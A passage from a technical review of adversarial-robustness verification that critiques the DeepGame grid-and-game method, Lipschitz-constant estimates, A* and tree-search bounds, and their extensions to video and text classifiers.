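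The same thing happens in almost any network. If the premise is true, every input in a cell has the class of the cell's centre, apart from ties. Neighbouring cells touch, and an input in both must have the class of both centres, so the centres have the same class. This holds for every pair of neighbouring cells, so the whole region has a single class and contains no adversarial example for the theorem's error limit to apply to.

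Ties allow one exception. With L∞ distance, the boundary between two classes, where their scores are tied, could run exactly along the walls between cells. This could happen in a network with one input if its margin fell at the maximum rate and reached 0 exactly halfway between two grid points. The nearest adversarial grid point would then be exactly half a cell beyond the boundary, which is the worst case that Wu and colleagues describe. Such a coincidence is very unlikely in a trained network with hundreds of inputs.

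A related lemma in the paper assumes only that if the centre of a cell has the correct class, so does the rest of the cell. Cells with a misclassified centre may contain both classes. A boundary can satisfy this condition by chance, for instance by running parallel to one side of the grid and falling between the centre and the correctly classified side of each cell it crosses. But the only test Wu and colleagues offer for this weaker condition is the margin premise, which fails whenever a boundary crosses the region in the usual way.

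Later work repeats the theorem without this restriction. Wu's 2020 thesis, *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, states it with the same premise. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) applies the same error bound to video. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the error as bounded "under the assumption of Lipschitz continuity". Every ReLU network is Lipschitz continuous, so a reader could easily conclude that the bound holds for all of them. There seems to be no published correction or reply.

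### What the grid does prove

The part of the argument about single cells is sound, and it is enough to prove a lower bound. A ball around the original input contains no adversarial example if the cells of some set of grid points cover it and the network gives every one of those points the original class with a margin greater than (L₁ + L₂) · w/2. The margins at other points don't matter, so a decision boundary further out doesn't invalidate the bound.

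For the two-input network, each margin has to exceed τ. With τ = 0.05, the 25 grid points within distance 0.10 have margins of at least 0.14. Their cells extend to distance 0.125, which is therefore a lower bound on the safe radius. The proof can't go further because the next ring of points includes (0.55, 0.25), whose margin of 0.04 is below τ. With τ = 0.01, the 1,089 grid points within distance 0.16 have margins of at least 0.02, so the lower bound rises to 0.165.

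The grid also gives upper bounds, so the true radius lies in a known range. With τ = 0.05 the radius is between 0.125 and 0.20, and with τ = 0.01 it is between 0.165 and 0.17. This is a weaker result than an error of half a cell, but it is correct.

*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), which comes from some of the same research, contains a theorem about grid search that is closer to this repaired version. Wu restates it in the thesis. If a grid covers a region, a function's smallest value on the grid exceeds its smallest value anywhere in the region by at most the Lipschitz constant times half a cell's width. The two-input network satisfies this bound. Within distance 0.17, the smallest margin is 0.04 on the grid with τ = 0.05 and 0 over the whole region, so the difference is less than the bound of 2 × 0.025 = 0.05.

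A limit on the error in the margin gives a limit on the error in distance only if we know how fast the margin falls. A Lipschitz constant gives only the fastest possible rate. Where the margin changes more slowly, an input with a margin of 0.04 may be far from any input with a margin of 0.

The thesis misapplies even the correct theorem in DeepTRE, a program that measures L0 distance. DeepTRE sets one pixel at a time to each value on a grid, then every pair of pixels, and so on. If none of the tested changes to t pixels alters the network's answer, it records t as a lower bound. With a spacing of 0.1, one-pixel changes to an MNIST image take 7,840 runs of the network and two-pixel changes about 31 million, which is feasible. But the program tests only ten values per pixel, and Wu treats the smallest confidence on the grid as the smallest anywhere. To rule out a different answer at the values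 in between, the smallest margin would also have to exceed the Lipschitz term, which the procedure doesn't check.

### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

Applying either the theorem or its repair to a real network requires computing a Lipschitz constant. Wu and colleagues consider a tight constant difficult to estimate, so they assume that some constant exists and work with a chosen τ instead. The game can then run without computing the constant, but nobody knows whether the chosen τ is small enough for a proof.

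The way to get a Lipschitz constant with the least computation is to multiply one number per layer. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes the method. Each number is the operator norm of the layer's weights, which is the most that the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. ReLU never increases a difference, so the product of these norms is an upper bound on how much the whole network can stretch it. For the margin between two classes, the last factor is computed from the difference between their rows of weights in the final layer.

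For the two-input network and L∞ distance, the product is 4. Changing both inputs by r can change the input to each ReLU by up to 2r, and adding the two ReLUs gives up to 4r. The true constant is 2, because the first ReLU rises fastest when x2 increases and the second when x2 decreases, so they can't both rise at their fastest together. The product is too large because it uses the worst case for each layer separately.

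The difference shows up in the simplest proof, which uses only the original input. The input's margin is 0.34, so no adversarial example can be closer to it than 0.34 divided by the constant.

| Points tested | Lower bound with constant 2 | Lower bound with constant 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original input only | 0.17 | 0.085 |
| Grid with τ = 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Grid with τ = 0.01 | 0.165 | 0.155 |

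With the true constant, a single point gives the exact safe radius, and the grids do worse. This result is particular to this example, where B's score rises at its maximum rate all the way from the original input to the nearest adversarial example. With the constant 4, the single point proves only half of the true radius, and the grids recover most of the other half. A grid is useful when the constant overstates how fast the margin falls, because it measures the margin again at every step.

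Real networks have more layers, and each can add to the overestimate. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that multiplying the layers' norms may give a loose bound for the whole network, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses this product as its "naive upper bound". One remedy is to compute a local constant, which holds only near a given input. According to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), constants for the whole input space are typically too loose to be informative, while local ones are tighter but intractable to compute exactly.

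*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) compares the main methods. CLEVER samples the network near an input and uses statistics of extreme values to estimate the local constant. It works on large networks and its estimates are often close, but they are not guaranteed, and one that is too small invalidates the proof. LipSDP replaces the exact problem with an easier one whose answer is never too small, but it needs much more computation. LipMIP computes the exact constant of a ReLU network on a limited region, which also takes a lot of computation.

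*ExLipBaB* (2026) also computes exact constants. It splits the input space into pieces where the constant is easy to find, much as an exact solver splits a verification problem into cases. But computing the exact constant is NP-hard, at least for ReLU networks and L2 distance, so a grid proof that depends on it first requires solving a problem that may be as hard as verification.

Some programs use only the single-point test. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes certifiers that multiply the constant by the radius and check whether the margin exceeds the product. This takes milliseconds per input and suits networks trained for this kind of robustness.

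The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network as a computer runs it has no Lipschitz constant. Murray tested three ordinary trained networks and found no false certificates among the test images at the usual radii. Murray then altered an MNIST network's weights to enlarge its rounding errors. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at L2 distance 0.3, but an attack showed that at least 24 of those certificates were false. A grid proof also needs to allow for rounding at each of its points.

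### The number of grid points

The largest obstacle is the size of the grid. Proving a radius of 0.125 with τ = 0.05 takes five values per input. Two inputs make 25 grid points, and the 784 values of an MNIST image make 5^784, or about 10^548. Pixels that are fully black or white can move in only one direction and need three values, but 3^784 is still about 10^374. A computer that ran the network a billion times a second for a year could test every combination of five values for 23 pixels.

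Wu and colleagues prove that the time needed to solve the game grows polynomially with d/τ and exponentially with the number of inputs. The growth in d/τ is polynomial only for a fixed number of inputs, which determines the exponent. Halving τ roughly quadruples the grid for two inputs, but multiplies it by about 2^784, or 10^236, for 784 inputs.

A loose Lipschitz constant has the same effect. If the constant is twice as large as it should be, the proof needs half the grid spacing to pass the same margins. Wu and colleagues write that the number of grid points is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant, which is backwards. The thesis changes this to "proportional", which is right for a single input, but with n inputs the number grows roughly as the nth power of the constant.

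The same limit applies in other fields. *ModelGuard* (2021), a paper on checking models while they run, describes a uniform grid spaced by the Lipschitz constant as the naive approach, because the grid quickly becomes too large as the number of parameters grows. The ModelGuard program uses a probabilistic guarantee instead.

A search for an adversarial example can skip most of the grid, but a proof of a lower bound has to account for every cell, either by checking it or by covering it with another argument. The single-point test is one such argument, and it covers a whole ball of inputs at once, with a radius limited by the Lipschitz constant. Bound propagation, which computes limits on every neuron's value for a whole set of inputs, is another, and it doesn't need a grid.

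### Proofs for a single feature

Feature robustness is easier to prove, because only the pixels in one feature move. In the two-input network, the features are x1 and x2. If only x1 may change, the nearest adversarial example is at x1 = 0.62, a distance of 0.22, where the first ReLU contributes 0.12 and the second 0.22, for a total of 0.34. If only x2 may change, the nearest is at x2 = 0.06, a distance of 0.34, because raising x2 instead would take a change of 0.44. The feature robustness is the larger of these two distances, 0.34, which is twice the safe radius. An attacker with a budget of 0.20 can succeed only by changing both inputs.

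The grid overestimates these distances too. With τ = 0.05, the nearest adversarial grid points are at 0.25 for x1 and 0.35 for x2. The error for x1 is 0.03, again more than half a cell. Wu and colleagues state the same half-cell limit for feature robustness and rely on the same premise, so the same objection applies.

The repaired proof works well here. B's score changes by at most 1 per unit of x2, so the original margin of 0.34 proves that changing x2 alone by up to 0.34 is safe, which is the exact answer. For x1 the maximum rate is 2, so the margin at the original input proves safety only up to 0.17. But the rate is 1 until x1 passes 0.5, when the first ReLU turns on. Measuring the margin at 43 points on a grid with τ = 0.01 proves safety up to 0.215, close to the true limit of 0.22.

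Feature robustness is the distance for the most resistant feature, so a proof for any one feature gives a lower bound on it. With five values per pixel, ten pixels give about 9.8 million grid points, which a small network can process quickly, but 20 pixels give about 10^14. The proof also covers only attacks that change no pixels outside that feature.

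## DeepGame (2020): how close the bounds came in practice

No computer can visit every grid point around an MNIST image, so DeepGame approximates the value of the game from above and below. Monte Carlo tree search looks for adversarial examples and lowers the upper bound. A second search works outwards from the original image and raises the lower bound, using the A* algorithm when the players cooperate and alpha-beta pruning when they compete. Wu and colleagues intended the bounds to approach each other as the program runs, so that a user could stop it at any time and still have a valid range.

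For a handwritten digit, DeepGame's lower bound was 0.012 and its upper bound was 2.84. The upper bound is sound, but the argument for the lower bound has gaps.

### Upper bounds from tree search

The tree search follows the same four steps as SafeCV's, but it uses the final distance itself as the reward, which the players try to make small. Every node also stores the best picture that any play through it has found. To choose the next child, the program gives each child j the weight

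d / (average distance) + √(2 ln n / n_j),

where d is the radius of the region and the second term is SafeCV's exploration bonus. It then draws a child at random, in proportion to the weights.

In SafeCV, the rewards were too small relative to the exploration bonus. Dividing d by the average distance corrects this. Every play ends inside the region or just outside it, so the quotient is rarely much below 1.

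Drawing the child at random, however, weakens the preference for good moves. Suppose d is 10 and a node has two children with average distances of 5 and 10. After many plays the bonuses are negligible and the weights approach 2 and 1, so the search still chooses the worse child in a third of its plays. The averages therefore need not converge to the value of the best play, which is the result that convergence proofs for tree search usually establish. The upper bound is still correct whenever the search stops, because it is the distance to the nearest adversarial example seen so far, which can only fall as the search continues.

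### Lower bounds from A*

A* is a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route to a goal. It keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet explored, and always continues from the one with the lowest estimated total distance. This estimate is the distance so far plus a guess at the remaining distance. A textbook chapter, artint.info's *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search*, calls the guess admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining distance. With an admissible guess, the first route to a goal that A* selects is the shortest, because a shorter one would have had a lower estimate and been selected earlier.

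In DeepGame, the cost is the distance from the original picture. To explore a state, the program takes every input value in every feature and tries raising and lowering it by τ. (Since it tries all the features anyway, Player I's choice makes no difference here.) The estimate for each resulting state is

distance so far + margin / (L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants from the grid theorem. In the two-input network they add up to 2. The search starts at distance 0 with a margin of 0.34, so the first estimate is 0.17. This is the same number as the single-point test gives, and it is a valid lower bound before the search has made a move.

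By the same test, every adversarial example is at least margin / (L₁ + L₂) away from the current state. Wu's thesis concludes from this that the guess is admissible.

### An estimate that can be too high

The thesis bounds the distance from the current state to an adversarial example, but A* needs a bound on how much more the distance from the original picture will grow. The two are the same only if distances add up along the route. Neither the article nor the thesis tests whether they do, and the checks below are new to this report.

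With L1 distance, the distances of individual moves add up as long as no move undoes an earlier one, because each move adds τ. The estimate can still be too high for a state reached by a move in the wrong direction. But A* finds the nearest adversarial grid point anyway, because the estimate is never too high along a direct route to it.

L∞ distances along a path can sum to more than the distance from start to end. In the two-input network with τ = 0.05, the state (0.55, 0.40) is at distance 0.15 and has a margin of 0.14, so its estimate is 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22. Four more moves lead to (0.60, 0.25), where class B scores 0.35. This adversarial grid point is only 0.20 from the original input. Three of the four moves lower x2 and add nothing to the distance, because x1 has already moved at least as far. Only the step in x1 from 0.55 to 0.60 adds to it, so the distance grows by 0.05 rather than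 the estimated 0.07.

L2 distance has the same problem. The state (0.40, 0.20) is at distance 0.20 with a margin of 0.14. The Lipschitz constants for L2 also add up to 2 in this network, so the estimate is 0.20 + 0.14/2 = 0.27. Three moves later the search can reach (0.55, 0.20), which is adversarial and lies at √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.25, closer than the estimate.

Any adversarial grid point that an ordinary A* search returns is at most one cell width further from the original input than the nearest one. This is because some route of single steps stays within half a cell of the straight line from the original input to the nearest adversarial grid point, and no estimate on that route exceeds the true distance by more than one cell width. One cell width is τ for L∞ distance, but it can be as much as 28τ for L2 distance on an MNIST image. In the two-input example, A* gets the right answer, 0.20,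 by moving x1 and x2 alternately.

### Tree levels mix near and far pictures

DeepGame gets its lower bound by unfolding the tree level by level, not from these estimates. Level k contains the pictures that take k moves to reach. If DeepGame finishes a level without finding an adversarial example, it records that level's distance from the original as the lower bound. The thesis's justification is that all nodes on a level are equally far from the original.

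That is already false after two moves. If both moves raise the same value, the L2 and L∞ distances are 2τ. If they change different values, the L2 distance is 1.41τ and the L∞ distance is τ. If the second move undoes the first, all distances, including L1, are zero.

This can produce a false lower bound. If the program records kτ as the bound for level k, then on the two-input network with L∞ distance and τ = 0.01 it records 0.21, because no play of 21 moves or fewer reaches an adversarial example. On level 22 it finds (0.62, 0.40) at distance 0.22 and stops, as if this were the nearest one. But (0.57, 0.23) is adversarial at distance 0.17. Reaching it takes 34 moves, 17 for each value, and a search that finishes each level before starting the next stops at level 22.

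If the search finishes level k and finds no adversarial picture within k moves, every adversarial grid point needs at least k + 1 moves, so its L1 distance is at least (k + 1)τ. The L2 and L∞ bounds are weaker because each move may change a different value. In that case, the L2 distance may be only √(k + 1) · τ, and the L∞ distance only τ. On an MNIST image, the L∞ bound would stay at τ until the search had finished 784 levels.

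### Alpha-beta pruning for single features

For the competitive game, DeepGame uses alpha-beta pruning, a standard method for games such as chess that skips moves that can no longer affect the result. In the cat photograph, an attacker needs to change five pixels in the grass or three in the sky. Once the program has found the value of five for the grass, it can stop searching the sky as soon as it finds an adversarial example there with three changes, because the result for the sky can't be higher than three and Player I can already get five by choosing the grass.

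The rules let Player I pick a new feature at every turn, but in the experiments, the program computes a bound for each feature separately and takes the largest, which is valid. It unfolds each feature's tree level by level too, so these bounds have the same weakness as those from A*.

### One handwritten 4

Wu illustrates the safe-radius search with an MNIST image of a 4, using L2 distance. After a few iterations, the nearest adversarial example was at 2.84 and the recorded lower bound was 0.012.

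The upper bound corresponds to a visible change, since turning eight pixels from black to white gives an L2 distance of 2.83. The lower bound allows only changing one pixel by three grey levels out of 256, or nine pixels by one level each. The upper bound is about 237 times the lower bound, and almost every attack that anyone would try falls between them.

Each iteration of the tree search typically took minutes. The A* iterations also took minutes at first, but up to hours once the tree had grown. One move from an MNIST image can lead to up to 1,568 pictures, two moves to about 1.2 million more, and three moves to about 640 million more.

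These counts also cast doubt on the bound of 0.012. If the program computed it as described, it can hardly have finished more than three levels, so 0.012 is at most three steps and τ is at least 0.004. Half a grid cell in L2 distance is 14τ, or at least 0.056, which is larger than the bound. The image may well be safe within 0.012, but searching the grid alone can't prove it. A proof would also require checking the margins at the grid points, and there is no such test in the account of this experiment.

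In a further experiment, Wu divided the same image into ten features and let the search change two of them, then three, and so on up to all ten, with 10 iterations of tree search and 1,000 of A* each time. The gap between the bounds widened as the number of features grew. The lower bound should fall somewhat, because the true safe radius can only shrink when more pixels may change. But a perfect search would also lower the upper bound, or at least not raise it, since every adversarial example from the smaller set of pixels is still available. The widening gap therefore suggests that the search becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows, even on an image of only 784 pixels.

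### A ship and a speed-limit sign

For feature robustness, DeepGame divided a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship into ten features by how strongly the pixels influenced the network's output. The most influential features roughly followed the ship's outline.

After one iteration of tree search, the most resistant feature was feature 4, with an adversarial example at L2 distance 2.38. After the second iteration it was feature 8, at 1.94, and after the third it was feature 9, at 1.75. By then the program had found an adversarial example within distance 1.75 in every feature, so 1.75 is a sound upper bound on feature robustness.

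The lower bound is less clear, because the thesis gives it as 0.48 in one sentence but also reports that the bound for feature 4 rose from 0.42 to 0.56. With either figure, the upper bound is only three to four times the lower one. This range is far narrower than for the handwritten 4, partly because feature robustness is easier to bound from below.

The other example is a "speed limit 70" sign from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs. It also had ten features, and in each of the first five, changing a single pixel fooled the network. For feature 1, alpha-beta pruning found this change at L1 distance 0.79, which Wu reports as part of the lower-bound calculation. But 0.79 is the distance to an adversarial example, so on its own it is an upper bound for that feature. It would also be a lower bound only if the search had ruled out all closer adversarial examples, including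 those made by small changes to many pixels at once.

The tree search found no adversarial example within the permitted distance in at least one feature of the sign, and Wu counts this as a win for Player I and the feature as robust. But a tree search that samples plays can't establish robustness, which would require an exhaustive search of the feature with the same check on the margins. Smaller features took seconds to minutes per iteration, and larger ones could take hours.

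### The attack comparison used a different search

DeepGame did better as an attack. Wu and colleagues compared it with five other programs, including DeepTRE and DLV (an earlier verifier from the same group), on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They did this in the rerun that produced the later SafeCV figures. The table gives the average number of changed pixels (L0 distance) and the average time.

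| Program | MNIST, pixels | MNIST, seconds | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| DeepTRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

DeepGame changed 14% fewer pixels than the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST and 19% fewer on CIFAR-10, and it was three to four times as fast. Only DeepTRE did better on CIFAR-10. The averages cover the adversarial examples that each program produced, so a program that fails on difficult images can get a lower average. The table has no column for failures.

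All of DeepGame's figures in this table come from A* with an inflated estimate, not from its tree search. The program multiplies its estimate of the remaining distance by a constant. A large constant makes the search favour states with a small margin, where an adversarial example is probably close, and give less weight to the distance already moved. This makes the attack fast, but the estimate is no longer admissible, so the figures provide no lower bound.

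When the guess is inflated, the Lipschitz constant hardly matters either, because it only rescales the margin, and the inflation rescales it again by an arbitrary amount. The search then weighs the number of changes against the margin.

The tree search that does appear in the table is SafeCV's, which changed more than four times as many pixels as DeepGame on MNIST. It is tempting to conclude that A* is the better search, but the programs also differ in their features. SafeCV used SIFT keypoints, while DeepGame grouped pixels by their influence on the network's answer. The comparison can't separate the two effects. (The article also reprints the traffic-light results from the SafeCV paper, with the same averages.)

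A search can use overestimates and still give a guarantee. *Finding Acceptable Solutions Faster Using Inadmissible Information* (Thayer and Ruml, 2010) uses inadmissible estimates, which may be too high, to choose what to explore next, and admissible estimates, which are never too high, to limit how much worse the result can be than the best. DeepGame would need an admissible estimate for L0 distance to do the same, and its grid theory doesn't cover L0.

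DeepTRE is fast partly because it tests many altered pictures in parallel on a graphics processor. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* reports that this made it 38 times faster on MNIST and 93 times faster on CIFAR-10, and describes its distances on MNIST as comparable to those of DeepGame and the Carlini-Wagner attack. In the table above, DeepTRE changed 78% more pixels than DeepGame.

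Attacks for L0 distance have since improved. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients. A count of changed values has no useful gradient, so the method replaces each value's contribution to the count with x²/(x² + σ), where x is the size of the change and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.1 then counts as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so gradient descent can gradually push small changes towards zero. After each step, the program also removes every change below a threshold, which it raises while the picture is adversarial and lowers otherwise.

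In tests on 18 networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, σ-zero found smaller changes than its competitors and was faster. The distances it found aren't comparable with DeepGame's, because σ-zero counts changed values instead of pixels and most of the networks were trained to be harder to fool. None of the attacks that Cinà and colleagues name as competitors is a game-based search.

### Lower bounds for changed pixels

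DeepTRE's upper and lower bounds for L0 were much closer together than DeepGame's for L2. The test used MNIST digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. For one image, chosen as a difficult case, the first adversarial example changed 27 pixels. When the program went from testing single pixels to testing pairs, the gap between the bounds fell from 26 pixels to 1. Over 5,300 images, the average safe radius was 2.1 pixels. The gap is easier to close when the distances are small whole numbers, because ruling out one-pixel and two-pixel changes is often enough. But DeepTRE's lower bounds also come from a grid search without the margin test.

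*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) avoids the grid. Its program, CoVerD, proves that a network is safe when all the pixels in a set vary at once, which an ordinary L∞ verifier can check. If every group of k pixels lies within at least one of these sets, the network is safe against any change to k pixels. In a picture of four pixels, for example, three sets of three pixels cover all six pairs. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs, so larger sets save many proofs, but each proof is harder. CoVerD predicts which collection of sets will take the least time without constructing them all first. For L0 proofs, *FocusBranch* (2026) uses branch and bound, which splits a verification problem into cases until it can settle each one.

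## The same method on video and on text

In 2020, members of the DeepGame team published two extensions of their method. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, by Min Wu and Marta Kwiatkowska, applies the game and the grid to video. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues apply Monte Carlo tree search to text, but they get their lower bounds from a different kind of method, which needs neither a grid nor a Lipschitz constant.

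### Moves that change motion

The video network sorts clips from the UCF101 collection into 101 human actions, such as hammer throw or floor gymnastics. It takes one frame per second as input, at 224 by 224 pixels. VGG-16 turns each frame into a list of features, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence one item at a time, combines these lists into a single answer.

For each pair of neighbouring video frames, a standard algorithm computes the optical flow, which records how far and in which direction the content at each pixel moves. The players change these flows rather than the pixels directly. Player I picks a flow, and Player II raises or lowers one of its values by τ. The program then uses the changed flow to redraw the later frame and runs the network on the new video. The players cooperate, and the distance is the difference between the original and changed flows.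 In one case, a barely visible change to the flow changed the network's classification from "long jump", at 100% confidence, to "floor gymnastics", at 86%.

Working with flows makes the search space smaller, but it is still too large for a grid. Five frames contain 752,640 pixel values, and the four flows between them cover 200,704 positions. A grid was already far from feasible for the 784 values of a handwritten digit.

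The upper bound comes from a gradient search instead of a tree search. The program changes one pixel at a time and measures the effect on the flow, the network's features and its loss, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. It then multiplies the change in features per unit of flow by the change in loss per unit of features to get the change in loss per unit of flow. Each frame has 50,176 pixels, so this takes about 30 minutes per frame.

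For the lower bound, Wu and Kwiatkowska use A* again, with an improvement they don't comment on. DeepGame's estimate of the remaining distance varied from state to state and could be too high. The video program uses the width of a grid cell as the estimate for every state. Adding the same number to every state's distance from the original doesn't change their order, so the program should explore grid points in order of that distance, and the first adversarial one it selects is the nearest.

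### Two videos and a brightness test

For a hammer-throw video, the upper bound was 5,670.31 after 20 iterations and the lower bound was 52.95 after 1,000, both measured as L2 distance between flows. For a floor-gymnastics video, the upper bound was 2,100.45, and the lower bound was 146.61 after 1,500 iterations. The upper bound was about 107 times the lower bound for the first video and about 14 times for the second. Each iteration took minutes, and later updates of the lower bound could take hours.

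Wu and Kwiatkowska state that the lower bound covers every input within that distance, not just the grid points. Their argument relies on DeepGame's grid theorem, so it has the same problem with its premise. Video adds a second gap because the Lipschitz constant limits how fast the scores change with the pixels, but the grid divides up the flows. A proof would also need a limit on how much the pixels can change when the flow changes by a given amount. Wu notes in the thesis that this relation depends on the algorithm that extracts the flow, and leaves it open.

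The same gap affects the upper bound. The altered video does fool the network, but the reported distance is that of the flow the program specified, and the extraction algorithm is not guaranteed to recover that flow from the redrawn frames.

The lower bounds also rose too quickly for an exhaustive search. Each flow has more than 100,000 possible changes of a single value by τ, all equally far from the original. A search in order of distance would still be testing these after 1,000 iterations, and its bound would not have moved, but the published bound rises steadily. Either the program varied only a small part of the flow, or it skipped most of the grid. The article gives no value for τ that would help to settle which.

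A brightness test is easier to reconstruct. Each move brightens a whole frame, and the distance is between pixel values. Wu reports a lower bound of 387.97 for the first five iterations and 548.68 by the tenth, and concludes that any frame-level brightening below 548.68 is safe. A frame has 150,528 values, so raising each of them by 1 gives an L2 distance of 387.98 for one frame and 548.69 for two. The step was therefore almost certainly 1, which is invisible on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The only grid points closer than 548.68 are videos with one frame brightened by one level. Brightening all five frames by one level gives a distance of about 868, which the bound doesn't cover.

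### Replacing words

A text network first converts each word to a vector, a list of numbers, using a table called an embedding. La Malfa and colleagues measure the safe radius in this space of vectors and allow only certain words to change.

The tree search replaces words in the text with others from the vocabulary. The first level of the tree has one node for each word in the text, and each further level changes one more word. At each node, the program samples 1,000 replacements from the words with the closest vectors. A filter removes replacements that don't fit the grammar, such as a verb in place of a noun.

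SafeCV and DeepGame scored plays by distance, but this search scores a node by how far the network's confidence falls. It uses the largest fall because an average over 1,000 replacements can hide the one that works. The upper bound is the distance to the closest successful replacement. When only one word may change, the tree has a single level, so the program just samples replacements for each word.

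On text, the moves need no grid spacing because the vocabulary is finite. The GloVe embedding, built from statistics about which words occur together, has 400,003 words. Trying each of them in every position of a 25-word text would take about 10 million runs of the network and give an exact answer for single replacements. Trying every replacement of two words at once would take about 5 × 10^13 runs.

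### A lower bound without a grid

For the lower bounds, La Malfa and colleagues adapted two existing programs, CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent ones. Both programs enclose each curved or bent function in the network between two straight lines. These lines are easy to add up from layer to layer, which gives limits on the final scores that hold for every point of a region.

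The two-input network from the first section shows how this works. In the square of radius 0.1 around (0.4, 0.4), the input to the first ReLU lies between −0.3 and 0.1. Over that range, the ReLU never rises above the line (z + 0.3)/4, where z is its input. The input to the second ReLU lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the line is (z + 0.2)/2. Adding the two lines shows that class B scores at most

0.75·x1 − 0.25·x2 − 0.05,

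which is 0.25 at its highest, in the corner (0.5, 0.3). Class A scores 0.34, so the whole square is safe. The same calculation works for every radius below 0.13. The true safe radius is 0.17, and treating each ReLU separately, as in the first section, proves only 0.11.

This took one pass through the network and no test points. It also scales far better than a grid. A 25-word text with 50 numbers per word has 1,250 inputs, and the method handles it without testing combinations of input values. However, the lines leave some slack at every ReLU, so the bound is usually smaller than the safe radius.

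### How far apart the bounds were

La Malfa and colleagues trained more than 20 networks, either three-layer convolutional networks or LSTMs with 256 hidden neurons. They used four collections: film reviews from IMDB, shorter film comments from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and two sets of news items, AG News and NEWS. The table gives average L2 distances over 100 texts from each collection, with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors and one word changed.

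| Collection | Longest text used, in words | Words with a successful replacement | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 100 | 5.1% | 0.133 | 0.39 |
| SST | 25 | 37.4% | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| AG News | 49 | 10.8% | about 0.04 | 0.438 |
| NEWS | 14 | 34.0% | 0.013 | 0.405 |

The upper bounds are 3 to 31 times the lower bounds, a much smaller gap than on a handwritten 4, where DeepGame's upper bound was 237 times the lower. But the two columns average over different words. The upper bounds include only words for which the search found a successful replacement, and these are probably easier to attack. The tree search took 12 to 76 seconds on average.

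The article's main results avoid this selection but introduce a worse distortion. They express distances as a share of the embedding's diameter, the largest distance possible between two word vectors, and count every word without a successful replacement as one full diameter. For SST with GloVe vectors, the average upper bound is 0.646, of which 0.626 comes from words for which the search found no successful replacement. A failed search doesn't provide an upper bound, so the average mostly measures how often the search failed.

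The lower bounds shrank sharply as the word vectors got longer. On SST, with an embedding trained together with the network, the bound fell from 0.623 with five numbers per word to 0.023 with 100, while accuracy rose from 75% to 82%. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that networks with small embeddings are more robust, and say that the tree search confirms it. But their single-word results on NEWS suggest the opposite, since the share of words with a successful replacement fell from 34.0% to 29.1% when the GloVe vectors grew from 50 numbers to 100. Part of the drop in the lower bounds may therefore come from the method, because straight-line limits tend to get looser as the number of inputs grows.

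Attacks succeed more often when more words can be replaced. On SST with GloVe vectors, the share of texts with a successful attack rose from 81.1% with one replacement allowed to 97.6% with four.

### Vectors that are not words

The lower bound covers the whole region, including infinitely many vectors that correspond to no word, while the tree search covers only the replacements it tries.

Because of this difference, even a perfect search and a perfect verifier might return different distances. The search would return the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer, and the verifier would return the distance to the nearest vector that does. If no word lies near that vector, the gap between the two bounds can't be used to judge either program. The mismatch is slight for pixels, which are stored at 256 evenly spaced levels, but larger for text, where a few hundred thousand words are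 scattered through a space of 50 dimensions.

For some IMDB reviews, the lower bound for a word was larger than the diameter of the embedding, so replacing that word with any other in the vocabulary cannot change the network's answer, even if the replacement has a different meaning or breaks the grammar.

For most texts, a region built around the permitted replacements is more useful. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the simplest version, which gives each word the smallest interval that contains the numerical values of all its synonyms. A proof for the resulting box covers every combination of synonyms. If each of 25 words has eight synonyms, that is 9^25 possible texts, or about 7 × 10^23. The box also contains many vectors that are not synonyms, so the proof can fail even if every permitted text is safe. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*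 (2021) uses a tighter region to train networks that resist word-substitution attacks. This region is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the synonyms.

Distance between word embeddings is also a poor guide to meaning. La Malfa and colleagues point out that GloVe places "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in similar sentences. The grammar filter doesn't help with this. Replacing "art" with "graffiti" in "this is art paying homage to art" made a network call a positive review negative, which looks like a real fault. But another successful attack replaced "many" with "worst" in a positive review, which might also change a human reader's judgment. Unlike a slight alteration to a photograph of a stop sign, replacing one word in a text may change the correct classification.

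### What came after 2020

In *When to Trust AI*, an overview of certification methods, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) describe the game-based search program for images and its extension to video, but no later system of this kind. Their example is a "keep right" sign, which they call certified safe up to an L2 distance of 1.463, with an upper bound of about 3. The lower bound of 1.463 comes from DeepGame's A* search, so the gaps in the argument for that search apply here too.

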